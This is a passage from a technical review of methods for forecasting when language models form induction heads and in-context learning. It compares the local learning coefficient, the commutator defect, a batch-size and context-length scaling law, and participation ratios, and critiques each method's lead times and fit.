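$$F_n = n\ell_n(w^*) + \lambda \ln n.$$

The first term favours a low loss and the second favours degeneracy. Suppose that one solution has a loss 0.01 lower than another but an LLC that is 10 higher. It becomes the more probable one when

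$$0.01\,n > 10\ln n,$$

which happens at about $n = 9{,}100$. If these are the only two solutions and the formula is exact, the better-fitting one has a probability of only about 1% with 8,600 samples, but 99% with 9,600. A small increase in the amount of data can therefore cause an abrupt switch to a solution with a lower loss and a higher LLC.

The current LLC alone doesn't predict when the switch will happen. If the new solution's LLC is 20 higher than the current one's, instead of 10 higher, the switch comes at about 19,800 samples, even though the current solution is the same. Predicting the switch would also require the loss and LLC of the new solution, which the model hasn't reached.

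The theory is about Bayesian inference, where $n$ is the number of data points, and doesn't directly describe gradient descent. Hoogland and colleagues use it as an analogy. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) examines how well the free energy can explain when small models grok, and calls measuring the LLC "extremely non-trivial".

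### Five stages in the language model

The table gives the changes in loss and estimated local learning coefficient (LLC) over the five stages of Hoogland and colleagues' language model. The stage boundaries are the points where the LLC estimate briefly levelled off.

| Steps | Change in loss (nats) | Change in estimated LLC | Main development |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Common pairs of tokens |
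| 900 to 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common sequences of three and four tokens |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token attention in the circuit heads |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads and in-context learning |
| 17,000 to 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | None identified |

The LLC fell in only one stage, immediately before the induction heads formed. It dropped by 1.57 while the model's previous-token heads were developing, then rose by 8.62 as in-context learning emerged. Hoogland and colleagues have no firm explanation for the fall, but suggest it may involve interaction between heads.

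Under the estimator's formula, this fall of 1.57 in the LLC means that the gap between the sampled weights' average loss and the checkpoint's loss narrowed by only $1.57/21.7$, or 0.07 nats. In the next stage the gap widened by $8.62/21.7$, or 0.40 nats, and the test loss fell by the same amount. If the checkpoint's loss on the sampling data fell equally, the sampled weights' average loss hardly changed while the induction heads formed. The rise in the LLC would then add little information beyond the fall in the checkpoint's loss. The earlier fall in the LLC does add some, because the sampled weights' average loss must have fallen by about 0.25 nats while the checkpoint's fell by only 0.18.

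### A single large rise in the regression model

Hoogland and colleagues applied the same method to their small transformer trained on in-context linear regression, and the LLC behaved quite differently.

| Steps | Change in loss | Change in estimated LLC | Main development |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Best prediction without using the context |
| 1,000 to 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | In-context learning |
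| 40,000 to 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Worse performance on unusually large inputs |
| 126,000 to 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | Further loss of robustness |
| 320,000 to 500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | None identified |

Here the model acquired in-context learning during a single rise of 149 in the LLC, with no dip beforehand. The LLC fell only later, when many layer-normalisation weights shrank to zero. Hoogland and colleagues think this shrinkage explains part of the fall, because the output no longer depended on many of the model's parameters.

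An alarm triggered by any fall in the LLC would have worked in the language model, but in the regression model it would have first gone off at least 20,000 steps after in-context learning had emerged. A levelling-off of the LLC is no more specific. In the language model, the LLC levelled off at steps 900, 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000, and only step 8,500 marks the beginning of in-context learning. In the regression model, the start and end of the second stage were also clearly visible in the loss.

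### Whether the dip could have served as a warning

The dip began 2,000 steps before in-context learning started to improve, but Hoogland and colleagues found its boundaries after training had finished. They used a Gaussian process to fit a smooth curve to all the estimates, then calculated the curve's slope against the logarithm of the training step. They placed boundaries where the slope was zero, or where it was closest to zero and below a chosen tolerance. The positions of the boundaries depend on the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing and the tolerance. Estimates from later in training also affect the fitted curve at step 6,500.

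A forecaster would have to wait until the LLC had fallen far enough to rule out noise. If the LLC falls at a steady rate between steps 6,500 and 8,500, an alarm that requires a fall of 1.0 goes off at about step 7,770, which leaves about 730 steps of warning. Requiring a fall of only 0.5 leaves about 1,360 steps but makes a false alarm from noise more likely.

Whether the language model's fall of 1.57 is meaningful therefore depends on how noisy its estimates are. In the regression model, repeating the sampling with different random seeds gave estimates with a standard deviation of 4.2, averaged over training. That is much larger than 1.57, but it can't be applied to the language model, which has a different loss and different sampler settings. Hoogland and colleagues also used the same batches and the same injected noise at every checkpoint, which probably makes the difference between two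 checkpoints more reliable than either estimate alone. The fall would be at least twice the noise only if that difference had a standard deviation of about 0.8 or less.

Repeated training runs provide better evidence that the dip is real. In Hoogland and colleagues' five runs with different seeds, the first four stages appeared every time. Noise alone would be unlikely to produce a dip at a similar point in all five. But these runs used the same architecture and settings, and the published comparison doesn't relate the timing of each dip to the timing of each onset. The method also hasn't been tested for false alarms.

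During the dip, the loss fell by an average of 0.09 nats per 1,000 steps, compared with 0.05 in the next stage, when in-context learning developed. A forecaster would therefore have to show that the LLC improves on a forecast from the loss curve.

Finally, the estimates take a lot of compute for a model this small. One estimate takes twice as many gradient steps as the dip's 2,000 training steps, although the chains can run in parallel. For the additional seeds, Hoogland and colleagues used fewer chains, which reduced the compute to about two TPU-hours per run. The number of sampling steps needn't grow with model size, so the estimates would take a smaller share of the total compute in a long training run.

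### What the LLC offers over other measures

Hoogland and colleagues present the LLC as an alternative to measures designed for a particular task, such as those for parity and modular addition. Researchers can use it to detect changes that don't stand out in the loss without first understanding the mechanism, so it is most useful for a capability whose circuit nobody has yet identified. However, a change in the LLC wouldn't show them which capability was about to appear, and they would need other evidence to find out what had changed. In the language model, for example, Hoogland and colleagues needed attention scores to connect the dip with previous-token heads.

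They also compared the LLC with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its trace is the total curvature over all directions, and its largest eigenvalue is the largest curvature in any direction. In the regression model, these two statistics showed only one of the four stage boundaries. Curvature and the LLC both rose early in the second stage, but curvature began to fall around step 20,000 while the LLC kept rising. In-context learning had already emerged by then, so the change in curvature gave no advance warning of it either.

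The steepest directions dominate both Hessian statistics, which may be why they miss most of the boundaries. The Hessian also can't distinguish a weight that affects the loss as $w^4$ from one that has no effect, because the second derivative at zero is zero in both cases. However, Hoogland and colleagues made this comparison only for the regression model, so it doesn't show whether Hessian statistics would reveal the dip in the language model.

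### Learning coefficients for individual heads

The LLC of a whole model can't show which part is changing, so Wang, Hoogland and colleagues defined two refined versions. In the weight-refined LLC, only the weights of one component, such as an attention head, vary during sampling. In the data-refined LLC, all the weights vary, but the loss is calculated on different data, such as a particular kind of text. The two can be combined.

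Wang and colleagues used the same kind of two-layer language model. The learning-coefficient curves for different heads were similar early in training and then diverged. A standard clustering method grouped the heads by the shape of their curves, and the groups matched the heads' functions, such as induction or predicting common token sequences. By the end of training, induction heads had lower coefficients than heads that had memorised many such sequences, which Wang and colleagues take to mean that induction is a simpler algorithm to specify.

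The data-refined LLC also distinguished the model's two induction heads. They had almost the same LLC on ordinary text, but one had a much higher LLC on code. When Wang and colleagues removed that head, the predictions that worsened most tended to involve punctuation and other syntax.

These results don't amount to a forecast, because the clustering used each head's entire curve and Wang and colleagues identified the heads' functions from the finished model. A forecaster at step 5,000 would have only the first part of each curve, where the heads are harder to tell apart.

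Another experiment by Wang and colleagues is closer to an early warning. They calculated each head's LLC on data from a one-layer transformer, which can predict simple token sequences but has no induction circuit. Early in training, these values closely followed those for ordinary text, but the two began to diverge around the stage of the dip. They interpret this as a relative loss of information about simple sequences. The LLC on the one-layer model's data began to fall for the first-layer heads that had memorised such sequences, while it was still rising for second-layer heads.

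This divergence might help explain the dip, since some heads may have been shifting away from simple predictions as they began to work together. Researchers could also measure it during training, because they can train the one-layer model in advance. But Wang and colleagues identify only the training stage in which it occurs and set no threshold for it, so its lead time is unknown.

### The commutator defect

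The commutator defect is much cheaper to measure. Starting from weights $\theta$, researchers take one gradient step on batch $A$ and then one on batch $B$. They return to the same starting point and take the steps in the opposite order. If $g_A(\theta)$ is the gradient on batch $A$ and $\eta$ is the step size, the two results are

$$\theta_{AB} = \theta - \eta g_A(\theta) - \eta g_B(\theta - \eta g_A(\theta)),$$

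$$\theta_{BA} = \theta - \eta g_B(\theta) - \eta g_A(\theta - \eta g_B(\theta)).$$

The defect is the distance between them, divided by the lengths of the two steps:

$$\mathcal{D} = \frac{\lVert \theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} \rVert}{\lVert \eta g_A \rVert\,\lVert \eta g_B \rVert}.$$

If the gradients are the same everywhere, the order doesn't matter and the defect is zero. Otherwise the first step changes the gradient for the second. For small steps, with $H_A$ and $H_B$ as the Hessians on the two batches,

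$$\mathcal{D} \approx \frac{\lVert H_B g_A - H_A g_B \rVert}{\lVert g_A \rVert\,\lVert g_B \rVert}.$$

The defect therefore depends on both curvature and gradient size, so a rising defect is not by itself evidence that the landscape has become more curved. For example, if the Hessians stay the same and both gradients become ten times smaller, the numerator falls tenfold and the denominator a hundredfold, so the defect rises tenfold.

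### Early warnings of grokking

In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu (2026) tested the defect on two tasks where small transformers grok. In SCAN, an encoder–decoder network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the Dyck task, a two-layer network reads a string of brackets and outputs the nesting depth at each position. The training sets contained only 2,048 examples for SCAN and 50 for Dyck.

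Xu raised an alarm when the median of five measurements exceeded 20 and was more than ten times its early value. This rule came from previous work on modular arithmetic, so Xu hadn't tuned it to the new tasks. Xu defined grokking as a test accuracy of at least 98% in three consecutive evaluations.

On SCAN, 12 of 13 runs grokked. The alarm came first in 11 of them and never went off in the other. On Dyck, 15 of 16 runs grokked, and the table of individual runs lists an earlier alarm for all 15, although the text counts only 14. Xu then fitted the lead time $\Delta t$ to the step at which each run grokked:

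$$\Delta t = 0.149\,t_{\text{grok}}^{1.18} \;\text{(SCAN)}, \qquad \Delta t = 0.239\,t_{\text{grok}}^{1.13} \;\text{(Dyck)}.$$

Because the exponents are above 1, the lead time is a larger share of training in slower runs. In the slowest runs, the alarm came 3% of the way to grokking on SCAN and 4% on Dyck. Xu argues that the defect is therefore most useful when training takes longest.

However, an alarm that carries no information about the date would produce a similar exponent. Suppose it always goes off at step 1,000. For runs that grok at steps 2,000 and 100,000, the lead times are 1,000 and 99,000, and the exponent between these two points is

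$$\frac{\ln 99}{\ln 50} \approx 1.17.$$

The SCAN results are similar. All the alarms came between steps 700 and 3,000, while grokking came anywhere from step 1,700 to step 115,000. Among runs with the same learning rate, the timing of the alarm was a poor predictor of when grokking occurred. Each cell lists the steps for three random seeds, in the same order.

| Task and learning rate | Alarm | Grokking |
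|---|---|---|
| SCAN, 0.0005 | 1,000; 1,500; 1,500 | 1,800; 16,000; 4,000 |
| SCAN, 0.0001 | 700; 1,700; 1,000 | 6,500; 7,000; 7,200 |
| Dyck, 0.001 | 200; 200; 200 | 2,900; 4,400; 7,500 |
| Dyck, 0.0001 | 13,500; 1,000; 9,000 | 29,000; 44,000; 32,000 |

In the last row, the earliest alarm came in the run that grokked last. The fitted formulas don't solve the problem, because they calculate the lead time from the grokking step, which is what a forecaster wants to predict. They also fail in slow runs. For the SCAN run that grokked at step 115,000, the formula gives a lead time of about 140,000 steps, which would put the alarm before the start of training.

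The lead times also depend heavily on the definition of grokking. In a separate analysis, Xu defined it as a single evaluation with an accuracy of at least 95%. The average lead then fell from about 4,700 steps to 800 on Dyck at a learning rate of 0.001, and from about 5,800 to 2,000 on SCAN at 0.0001.

Spectral measures were less consistent than the defect. One measure was how much of the weights' movement since the start of training lies along a single direction. This share began to fall before grokking on Dyck but was still rising after grokking on SCAN. On both tasks, the largest singular value of the query weights, which measures how much they stretch an input in one direction, separated from the second largest only after grokking. In modular arithmetic, this separation came before grokking.

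### Interventions on the defect

To test whether the defect reflects a cause of grokking, Xu disturbed training in several ways. Two were meant to increase the defect: a single large push along a direction derived from the commutator, and repeated noise at right angles to the gradient. Two others restricted the part of the gradient outside the subspace in which the weights had mainly moved during an ordinary run, one by removing it and the other by penalising it.

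On Dyck, the push brought grokking forward from about step 2,900 to step 1,500, and the noise made it about 40% faster. Removing the outside part of the gradient delayed grokking to about step 4,500, and the penalty also delayed it.

On SCAN, the network grokked at about step 8,500 with added noise, but it did not grok within the training budget after the large push. Removing part of the gradient delayed grokking to about step 28,500, and with the penalty the network did not grok at all. Xu reports that noise gave a 32% speed-up over the fastest ordinary run, but that run grokked at about step 9,500, so the speed-up was about 11%. A 32% speed-up would fit a baseline of about 12,500 steps, which is within the range of 9,500 to 17,500 for the three ordinary runs.

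These experiments show that movement outside the main subspace affects when grokking happens. They don't isolate the defect, because adding noise or removing part of the gradient changes training in other ways.

### The defect in runs that never generalise

Xu's companion paper on modular arithmetic, *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), compares tasks that led to grokking with tasks that didn't, which is necessary to look for false alarms. Xu trained small transformers on six operations modulo 97. Four, including addition and multiplication, led to grokking, but $a^2 + ab + b^2$ and $a^3 + ab$ never did.

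The defect grew in all six cases. It reached at least 513 times its early value in runs that grokked, and between 30 and 50 times in the two operations that never generalised, still well above the alarm rule's tenfold threshold. Xu acknowledges that the two groups can be separated only in retrospect, because their curves overlap early in training. A threshold of 100 times the early value would separate the finished runs, but it would give a useful warning only if the defect crossed it well before accuracy improved.

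When Xu trained networks without weight decay on the operations that normally grok, the defect accelerated about as much but the networks did not generalise. Xu concludes that the defect can detect a reorganisation of the loss landscape but can't predict whether generalisation will follow.

The later study of SCAN and Dyck reports no false positives among six control runs without weight decay, based on the fact that none of the six grokked. Ruling out false positives would require showing that the defect stayed below its threshold in those runs.

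The interventions had a different effect on modular arithmetic. Pushing the weights along commutator directions made no difference, and all 27 runs generalised at around step 3,200. Removing all movement outside the main subspace prevented grokking in all 12 runs. Restricting training to a random subspace of the same size also prevented it, presumably because 16 dimensions are too few for a network with 290,000 weights. Partial restriction is more informative, since restricting training to the main subspace at three-quarters strength delayed grokking by 600 to 800 steps, while restricting it to a random subspace at intermediate strengths caused a delay of less than 50 steps.

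### Applying the defect to in-context learning

All the lead times for the defect concern grokking, and there appears to be no published test of whether it forecasts the onset of in-context learning. The nearest work on language models, *Commutator Memory* (2026), uses the same dependence on order to infer which of two updates came first from the weights after both. Its inferences were correct 91.7% of the time across four language models, but it doesn't examine when a capability appears.

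The grokking results may not carry over to language models. As a network memorises a small training set, its gradients can become very small, which may raise the defect. A language model's loss remains well above zero, so its gradients don't vanish in the same way. The defect might never reach the tenfold threshold, or other changes early in training might push it past the threshold.

A test would take fairly little compute. Each measurement of the defect takes four gradient calculations, so five measurements take 20, compared with about 4,000 for one LLC estimate. Taking five measurements every 100 steps in the two-layer language model would add about 20% to the training compute.

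## Predicting the onset from batch size and context length

The strongest published forecast for an internal signal to beat uses only two settings, both known before training starts: the batch size $B$ (sequences per update) and the context length $C$ (tokens per sequence). Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) proposed a formula that combines them in *Predicting the Formation of Induction Heads*. They published the final version at ICML 2026, with more models and a new fit.

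### The training runs

The preprint describes two series of two-layer GPT-2-style models, each trained on a billion tokens of English web text from CC100. In one series, the batch size ranged from 4 to 512 with a context of 1,024 tokens. In the other, the context ranged from 4 to 2,048 tokens with a batch size of 16. The final version adds seven models with 125 million parameters and seven with 350 million. It also adds six Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, all trained with a batch size of 1,024 and a context of 2,048. The total is 35 models, excluding the three shortest contexts, where no induction heads formed.

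For each model, Aoyama and colleagues tracked the highest prefix-matching score of any head. They fitted three connected straight lines to the curve, for the flat start, the steep rise and the final plateau. The onset is the point where the first two lines meet, so it marks when induction attention starts to rise, not when the ICL score crosses a threshold. In the preprint, checkpoints beyond 100 million tokens are 100 million tokens apart, which limits the precision of later onset estimates.

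### The fitted law

The final version fits a straight line to the logarithms:

$$\ln U = \alpha + \beta \ln B + \gamma \ln C,$$

where $U$ is the number of updates before the onset. The result is

$$U \approx \frac{T}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}, \qquad T = e^{13.26} \approx 574{,}000.$$

Each update processes $BC$ tokens, so the number of tokens before the onset is

$$N = UBC \approx T\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}.$$

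Doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates before the onset by 23% but increases the number of tokens by 55%. Doubling the context length reduces updates by 35% and increases tokens by 30%. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that an update based on more tokens is of higher quality, so the model needs fewer updates, but not few enough to offset the extra tokens in each one.

Model size had no significant effect. As a third predictor, it had an exponent of −0.003, which means a model 100 times as large would need about 1% fewer updates. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.13 to 0.125, so the data are also compatible with such a model needing 45% fewer updates or 78% more. The lack of a clear effect is consistent with the similar onset times that Olsson and colleagues saw across model sizes.

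### How accurate the law is

Aoyama and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.98 between the logarithms of the predicted and observed onsets. They calculated it in-sample, on the same models they used to fit the law. The correlation also can't show whether the law's constant factor is right, since doubling every prediction would leave the correlation unchanged.

They also ran a five-fold cross-validation, in which they fitted the law to 28 models, predicted the other seven, and repeated this until every model had been held out once. They scored the predictions by

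$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{sum of squared errors of the law}}{\text{sum of squared deviations from the mean}},$$

using logarithms of the number of updates. The five values range from 0.77 to 0.93, with an average of 0.85. At 0.85, the law's typical error is about 39% of the error from guessing the average onset for every model, so it easily beats that constant guess.

In the cross-validation, a held-out model may have the same batch size and context length as models used to fit the law. The six Pythia models share both settings, so unless one fold held out all six, each Pythia model was predicted from a fit that included at least one other. The paper doesn't state how the models were divided. The cross-validation therefore shows that the law works for more models of the same kinds, but not that it works for new settings or new data.

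Repeating six configurations with three random seeds each shows the errors in more detail. The table converts the published averages from logarithms of updates to millions of tokens and compares them with the law's predictions, calculated with unrounded exponents.

| Batch size | Context length | Observed onset | Onset from the law | Error of the law | Typical spread between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
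| 16 | 64 | 21 | 16 | 21% early | 15% |
| 16 | 256 | 28 | 28 | 1% late | 16% |
| 16 | 1,024 | 53 | 48 | 10% early | 7% |
| 16 | 2,048 | 94 | 62 | 34% early | 2% |
| 128 | 1,024 | 127 | 177 | 39% late | 5% |
| 512 | 1,024 | 426 | 424 | Under 1% | 8% |

The law is off by more than a third in two of the six configurations. Seeds differ by 5% or less, so chance differences between runs are unlikely to explain the errors. A power law requires each doubling to have the same percentage effect, but here the effect shrinks. Each doubling of context length reduced the number of updates by 31% between 256 and 1,024 tokens, but by only 11% between 1,024 and 2,048. Each doubling of batch size reduced it by 33% between 16 and 128, but by only about 8% between 128 and 512. The exact amount of shrinkage is less certain because the widely spaced checkpoints make the onsets above 100 million tokens less certain.

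### The date for Pythia

Pythia's settings are $B = 1{,}024$ and $C = 2{,}048$. The following is an arithmetic application of the law, not a date that Aoyama and colleagues published:

$$N \approx 574{,}000 \times 1{,}024^{0.63} \times 2{,}048^{0.38} \approx 0.82 \text{ billion tokens},$$

or about 390 updates. With unrounded exponents it is 0.86 billion. Separate fits for the other three measures of onset give 0.68 billion for the average rank of the correct token, 0.89 billion for logit attribution and 0.95 billion for accuracy, which tends to lag behind the attention scores. None of these is an independent forecast, because the Pythia models were part of the fit.

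The preprint gives a different date because it uses a simpler formula. Its fit had an intercept of 13.5 and exponents of −0.51 and −0.56, which Aoyama and colleagues rounded to −0.5:

$$U = \frac{T}{\sqrt{BC}}, \qquad N = T\sqrt{BC}.$$

They give $T$ as 750,000 in one place and as $10^{5.7}$, or about 501,000, in another. For Pythia, the first value puts the onset at 1.09 billion tokens and the second at 0.73 billion. The rounding probably explains the difference. Replacing the fitted exponents with −0.5 multiplies the predicted number of updates by $B^{0.01}C^{0.06}$, which is about 1.56 for a batch size of 16 and a context of 1,024. The constant has to fall by a similar factor to compensate. The value of 750,000 is close to $e^{13.5}$ and belongs with the unrounded exponents, while 501,000 suits the square-root formula. (The preprint's main text also prints $U = T\sqrt{BC}$, which is the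 formula for tokens. Its appendix has the correct one for updates.)

The final version removes the ambiguity by giving the constant only as $e^{13.26}$. Combining the old value of 750,000 with the new exponents would yield 1.07 billion tokens for Pythia, 31% more than the published fit implies.

Given the flattening in the seed table, the onset could also come later. If larger batches and contexts did not reduce the number of updates below the roughly 810 needed at a batch size of 512, Pythia would reach the onset at about 1.7 billion tokens.

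### Two models outside the fit

The two-layer language model of Hoogland and colleagues was not part of the fit, so it is a fairer test. It was trained on 100 sequences of 1,024 tokens per update, for which the law predicts an onset at about 0.15 billion tokens. Prefix matching actually began to rise at 0.87 billion tokens, about six times the predicted value.

Olsson and colleagues trained their smallest models on about a million tokens per update with a context length of 8,192, which implies a batch size of around 120 sequences. For these values, the law predicts onset at about 0.37 billion tokens, compared with an observed range of 1 to 3 billion.

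Several differences could explain these errors. The law has no term for the learning rate, and Aoyama and colleagues used the same peak learning rate in all the models they trained. Under gradient flow, halving the learning rate doubles the number of updates needed to reach any given point. The learning-rate warm-up also lasted 1.5 billion tokens in Olsson and colleagues' small models but only 10 million in those of Aoyama and colleagues. Hoogland and colleagues' model had a smaller vocabulary and no MLPs. The constant $T$ has to account for all such differences, so a forecaster with a new training setup would need at least one earlier run to estimate it.

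### Whether induction heads form at all

The law predicts an onset point for every combination of batch size and context length, including those where no onset occurs. When both are 16, it predicts onset before 10 million tokens, but Aoyama and colleagues found no induction heads in that model after a billion tokens. They found none with context lengths of four and eight tokens either. In such short contexts, a head can get a high prefix-matching score by chance because it has few tokens to attend to, so they simulated random attention and required scores above 0.72, 0.35 and 0.16 for contexts of 4, 8 and 16 tokens.

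The failure likely occurs because short pieces of this text contain almost nothing for the model to copy. In more than 95% of the pieces of 16 tokens or fewer, no pair of neighbouring tokens occurred twice. The architecture doesn't impose this limit. In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Tom Lieberum of the University of Amsterdam reported that induction was easy to learn on synthetic data with a context of only four tokens.

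Aoyama and colleagues separated the effect of repetition from the effect of context length by selecting pieces of text with more or fewer repeated pairs. With the batch size and context length fixed, more repetition produced stronger induction heads but didn't change when the rise began. For larger changes in the data, they defined two quantities:

- Frequency is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the context.
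- Reliability is the share of those repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before.

In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Of those four, the second A is again followed by B and the second E by F, so the reliability is 0.5. If $c(w)$ is the number of times token $w$ appears in a sequence of length $n$, and $c(b)$ the number of times pair $b$ does, then

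$$\text{frequency} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_w \max(c(w)-1,\,0), \qquad \text{reliability} = \frac{\sum_b \max(c(b)-1,\,0)}{\sum_w \max(c(w)-1,\,0)}.$$

They trained 50 models on artificial text with different values of frequency and reliability. The text otherwise followed the pair statistics of CC100. Induction heads formed only when both values were high enough, and reliability mattered more. The heads formed with a frequency of 10% and a reliability of 30%, but not with a frequency of 30% and a reliability of 10%. Both settings contain the same number of repeated pairs, since the product of the two values is 0.03 in each, but in the second setting a model that predicts the earlier continuation is usually wrong.

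The boundary in artificial text doesn't apply directly to natural text. No model trained on artificial text with a reliability of 10% formed induction heads. In CC100, the average reliability at a context of 64 tokens is only 7%, yet induction heads formed. One possible reason is that every token in the artificial text has the same repetition rate, whereas in natural text some words, such as names, may repeat much more reliably than others. The model would then learn from those words despite the low average.

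The type of text also matters. With the same tokenizer, the average frequency and reliability at 16 tokens are 5% and 2% in CC100, but both are about 17% in the Pile. A model trained on the Pile might therefore form induction heads with a shorter context than one trained on CC100, but Aoyama and colleagues did not train models to check this.

Aoyama and colleagues ran a third experiment on fully synthetic data to see which other properties matter. When frequency and reliability were both 90%, induction heads formed for every distribution of token frequencies, as long as each token affected the next. At 10% and 30%, near the boundary, they formed only when the tokens also fell into categories with similar behaviour and followed a Zipf distribution, in which a few tokens are very common and most are rare. When tokens did not affect their successors, prefix matching stayed low even with 90%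 repetition, but other measures of induction rose. The repetition rule makes such tokens predictable, and the researchers suggest that these models may have found another mechanism. Whether a run counts as having an onset can therefore depend on the measure.

### Why the quadratic result points the other way

Under the law, doubling the context length reduces the number of updates before the onset by 35%. In the solvable model of *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, doubling the number of pairs in the context makes the onset about four times as late. The two results measure the effects of different changes, so they need not conflict.

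The solvable model trains on exact average gradients, so batch size has no effect and a longer context can't make the gradient more accurate. Its loss counts only the final prediction, so extra pairs compete for the model's attention without adding anything to predict. A language model predicts at every position, which means that a longer context adds more predictions to each update.

The solvable model also has a matching item in every sequence, however short, whereas in natural text, longer contexts contain more useful repetition. In CC100, frequency rises from 17% at 64 tokens to 46% at 1,024, and reliability from 7% to 14%. The quadratic result isolates the growing difficulty of finding the right token, while the law measures the net effect of that difficulty, the extra predictions and the extra repetition. To test the quadratic result in a language model, researchers would have to lengthen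 the context while keeping the number of predictions and the amount of repetition constant. Halving the batch size whenever the context doubles would keep the number of tokens per update the same, but the amount of repetition would still differ. The law still predicts 16% fewer updates in that case, since $2^{0.37-0.62} \approx 0.84$.

Aoyama and colleagues also trained models with a batch size of 128 and contexts from 64 to 4,096 tokens. The onset became later again at large contexts. They suggest that the benefits of more tokens and more repetition level off while the difficulty of finding the right token keeps increasing. They stress that they haven't established this cause or shown that the reversal is systematic. If they are right, the law applies only up to a certain context length, and beyond it will predict onsets that are too early.

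### What an internal signal could add

When researchers repeat a run with a new seed, they can predict its onset fairly well from the onset of the previous run. The typical spread between seeds was only 2% to 16% in the six repeated configurations. An internal signal therefore has little room to improve the prediction, and noisy measurements or widely spaced checkpoints could easily hide any improvement.

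A signal has more room to improve on the law's predictions in new configurations. The law predicted onset 34% too early for one configuration and 39% too late for another, with little variation between seeds in either. A useful signal would come late relative to the predicted onset in the first configuration and early in the second. Researchers could test this by calculating the law's error for each run and checking whether the signal's timing predicts that error.

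Monitoring internal signals could help most with unfamiliar data and training setups. In the run by Hoogland and colleagues, the law predicted onset at 0.15 billion tokens, but previous-token attention in the circuit heads didn't begin to rise until about 0.67 billion. Monitoring those heads would have shown that the law was wrong, if researchers had known which heads to watch. An internal signal could also show that a run with too little repetition isn't developing an induction circuit, whereas the law would still predict an onset.

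An interrupted run poses another problem for the law, because its formula assumes that the batch size and context length stay constant. If they change, a forecaster could treat each update as completing a fraction

$$\frac{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}{T}$$

of the wait, and predict the onset when the fractions add up to one. This assumes that progress under the old settings carries over in full, which the experiments of Aoyama and colleagues did not test. It also ignores any change in the learning rate, the data or the optimiser's stored averages when training resumes. A measurement of the current weights would include the effects of everything that has happened so far, but researchers would still need to know how quickly the circuit grows under the new settings.

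## Tests on released language-model checkpoints

With released checkpoints, researchers can look for early signals in models much larger than they could afford to train. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) is the most direct attempt so far, and it uses a measure called the participation ratio.

### The models and the definition of onset

Xu tracked every attention head in Pythia 1B and in two models from the Allen Institute for AI, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, uses about one billion of its seven billion parameters for each token. Token counts in the table are in billions.

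| Model | Attention heads | First checkpoints used | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 128 | 0.002, 0.008, 0.03, 0.13, 0.54, 1.07, 6.29 | 300 |
| OLMo 1B | 256 | 2, 10, 23, 52 | 3,048 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 256 | 20, 41, 104, 419 | 5,117 |

At each checkpoint, Xu ran the model on 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens. Each sequence contains a pair of random tokens, A B, and ends with a second A. Selectivity compares a head's attention from the second A to a target position with the attention that position would get if the head attended evenly to the whole context:

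$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\text{attention to the target}}{1/(T-k)}.$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the context and $k$ is the number of target positions. For induction, the only target is B. A head counts as an induction head at a selectivity of 50, and as a previous-token head at 100. By this formula, a selectivity of 50 means that about 20% of the head's attention goes to B. But the formula caps selectivity at 255, and some published values are much higher. The calculation probably divides by the head's average attention to the other positions instead, in which case 50 means about 16%.

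These thresholds mark when a single head's attention pattern appeared, not when in-context learning began. Xu did not measure the ICL score, and the finished models ranked B first in only 1% to 5% of the test sequences.

### The participation ratio

The participation ratio estimates how many dimensions a head's output uses. For each head, Xu collected the output at the second A into a matrix with one row per sequence. The matrix's singular values $\sigma_i$ measure how far the outputs extend in each of several independent directions. The ratio is

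$$\text{PR} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}.$$

Suppose there are only two singular values, 3 and 1. Their squares are 9 and 1, so $p_1 = 0.9$ and $p_2 = 0.1$, and the ratio is $e^{0.325} \approx 1.38$. If the two values were equal, the ratio would be 2, and if one were zero, it would be 1. (The name more often refers to $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, which gives 1.22 in the first case.)

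A head whose output points in the same direction for every sequence has a ratio of 1. The ratio rises when the output starts to vary with the text. A head might start to respond to the text before it responds in the way induction requires, so the ratio could rise early. A forecaster can compute the ratio from a single checkpoint without knowing the final circuit.

However, the ratio doesn't show what the head is responding to. The second A is a different random token in each sequence, so a head that attends only to its own position can also have a high ratio.

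### What the claim covers

Xu claims that for all ten final induction heads in the sample, the ratio is elevated "at or before" the first checkpoint at which the head qualifies. Three of the heads are from Pythia, three from OLMo and four from OLMoE. The main example is L4·H4 (layer 4, head 4), the strongest induction head in the fully trained Pythia 1B.

| Tokens (billions) | Participation ratio | Induction selectivity |
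|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 0.13 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.54 | 27.4 | 0.2 |
| 1.07 | 13.2 | 3.9 |
| 6.29 | 48.1 | 171.8 |
| 20.97 | 35.6 | 150.7 |
| 299.89 | 28.3 | 181.6 |

In this head, the ratio clearly rose first. At 0.54 billion tokens it had increased tenfold, while the head still gave B less attention than an even spread would. The ratio then halved before rising again. An alarm with a threshold of 15, which Xu uses for another model, would have gone off at 0.54 billion tokens. Requiring two consecutive readings above 15 would not have triggered it until 21 billion tokens, well after the head had qualified.

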